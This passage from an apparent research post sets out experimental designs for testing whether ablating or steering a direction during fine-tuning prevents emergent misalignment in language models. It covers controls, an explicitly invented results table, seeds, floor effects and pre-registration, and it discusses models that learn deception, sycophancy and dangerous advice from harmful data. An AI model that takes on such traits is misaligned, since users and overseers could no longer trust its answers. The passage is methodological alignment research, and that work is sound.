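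None of these experiments used training-time ablation, so they do not show that ablated models behave the same way, but they do suggest a test. If an ablated model becomes misaligned under some cue much more readily than the original model does, the ablated model must have learned part of the trait and kept the capacity to express it. The original model has to receive the same cues, as it did in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, because a prompt to be malicious can affect any model.

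For an ablated model, the strongest cue for misalignment might be the projection itself, because the model learned its task with the component set to zero and no longer runs in that state after training. Researchers could switch the projection back on at test time. If misalignment appeared only then, the model would have learned the trait but tied it to the edited state. For preventative steering, the corresponding test is to add the vector back, and to apply the same vector to the untouched model as a control.

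Nadaf's edited model gives a small example of a cue's effect. An inoculation-style prompt raised the model's margin for misaligned answers without any injection. The reported rise is above his threshold in the paper's main text but below it in the appendix, so the result is best treated as suggestive.

### An invented case

The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on harmful data in four ways and measure misalignment on the same held-out questions:

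| Training run (invented) | Misaligned answers | Drop from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28% | – |
| Target direction ablated | 2% | 26 points |
| Usage-matched random direction ablated | 20% | 8 points |
| Lower learning rate, at the same training fit as the target run | 12% | 16 points |

A reader who saw only the first two rows would attribute a 26-point reduction in misaligned answers to ablating the target direction. With the random control included, that would fall to 18 points. But training at the lower learning rate without any ablation leaves 12% of answers misaligned, so the target run is only 10 points better than the best alternative.

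The rival explanations' shares may overlap, so adding them does not show that they account for 24 of the 26 points and the direction for only 2. The random ablation may have reduced misalignment partly by slowing training, in which case some or all of its 8 points are already counted in the 16. Together, the rival explanations account for 16 points if the overlap is complete and may account for 24 if there is none. They could account for more than 24 if each makes the other more effective.

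The researchers could settle much of this with one more run in which they ablate the random direction and lower the learning rate together, again at equal fit. A result near 12% would mean that the two effects overlap almost completely, while one near 4% would mean that they are largely separate.

The 10 points do not measure mediation either, because the ablation could produce all of them by damaging the model's ability to play a bad character, which neither control would do. The ablation could also have left less of the trait to learn. If the ablated model played villains as well as the original did, and the clamped run gave a similar 2%, mediation would become the best explanation for much of the remaining drop.

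### A combined design

These tests are more useful together, because each is weak against a different rival. A reasonable experiment would use a narrow task that survives the ablation and proceed in this order:

1. Train the ordinary and target-ablated models. Check role-play, harmful cues and training loss on the finished models, with the edit off and on. If the ablated model cannot play a villain, or has barely learned the data, stop and change the edit or the dataset.
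2. Replace the direction prompt by prompt in the ordinary model, with a random control. This needs no further training and estimates the direction's part in expression.
3. Train the rivals on the same harmful data: usage-matched random ablation, a lower learning rate and a KL penalty. Add the clamped run.
4. Train on matched harmless data with and without the ablation.
5. Ablate in only the early part of training, and in only the later part.
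6. Continue the target run well beyond the usual length. If misalignment returns, patch whole layers to find where, and then replace the original direction alone to see whether the trait has rerouted.

With five seeds per condition, steps 1 and 3 together take 30 short fine-tuning runs, and steps 4 and 5 take 10 each, for a total of 50. Step 6 adds some longer runs, and finding the right KL strength takes a few extra. The random control should use a new direction for each seed so that its average does not depend on a single draw.

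The results could easily be mixed, and some mixed results would support clearer conclusions than "the direction mediated the generalization". If the target run outperforms every rival run but replacement barely reduces misalignment in the ordinary model, the trait probably required the direction to form but was later expressed through other mechanisms. If replacement removes most of the misalignment but the trait forms readily under ablation, ordinary training used the direction, but the trait can form without it.

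### Seeds and floor effects

Differences between training runs can be as large as the differences that matter here. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three open models became misaligned in one training run and not in the other. Generating more answers from one trained model cannot reveal this variation.

If runs in each condition of the invented case vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the 95% interval for the 10-point advantage is about 1 to 19 points with three seeds per condition and about 4 to 16 with five. With one seed per condition, the researchers have no basis for an interval.

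Floor effects arise because the misalignment rate cannot go below zero. If ordinary training produces a rate of only 5%, a good rival might leave 1% and the target 0%, which would be hard to distinguish. To avoid this, Nadaf required a published misaligned model to reach 15% on his questions before he trained anything, and it reached 27.9%.

In his separate insecure-code runs, misaligned answers were rare, which left less room for a difference to show. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the harmless framing looks worse on these figures. The log-probability margin differed between the two groups in the expected direction. A continuous measure like this helps when rates are near zero, but it can also change for reasons that never affect the model's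 answers.

A result of zero also needs a confidence interval. Nadaf's bootstrap gives the ablated model's 0.0% an interval of zero width, because it resamples the observed questions, and resampling zeros can only produce more zeros. If his 2,100 answers were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. But the answers came from 83 groups of related questions. If each group counts as one observation, up to about 3.6% of such groups could produce misaligned answers at the same confidence level.

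An average can also hide a trait that survives in one area. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ widely across them. These profiles could help separate the explanations, because a model that had merely learned slowly should resemble an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary run on all eight behaviours. If ablation removed deception but left dangerous advice, slow learning would explain the result poorly. The benchmark used one seed for each fine-tune, so researchers would first need to measure how much the profiles vary between runs.

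### Fixing predictions in advance

With seven tests and several rivals, researchers could find a comparison that favours almost any explanation. They can avoid this by writing down their predictions before training. The plan should name the direction and layers, the measure of training fit, how close a match must be, the number of seeds, and the smallest advantage over the strongest rival that would count in favour of mediation. It should also say how they will choose the strongest rival. Picking the lowest of many noisy control runs tends to make the rival look stronger than it is, so the comparison should use averages over seeds.

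Before collecting data on models that give up correct answers under pressure, Aamir and Bin Adil published six hypotheses, the thresholds for passing and the order of the experiments. They also ran the same method on a direction that should exist in every model. That direction passed in all eight models, so a failure elsewhere was unlikely to be a fault in the method. They predicted that a user's objection would turn more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct at every model size, but the opposite happened in the largest Qwen model.

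The plan should also say when to stop sampling. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment makes an ordinary confidence interval misleading. Asiaee describes intervals that remain valid however often researchers look. The simplest version needs about 31,000 samples to estimate a misalignment rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,600 when the sample size is fixed in advance. A version that adapts to the variation in the data reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments. For most fine-tuning studies, it would be simpler to fix the number of samples beforehand and put the remaining effort into more training seeds.
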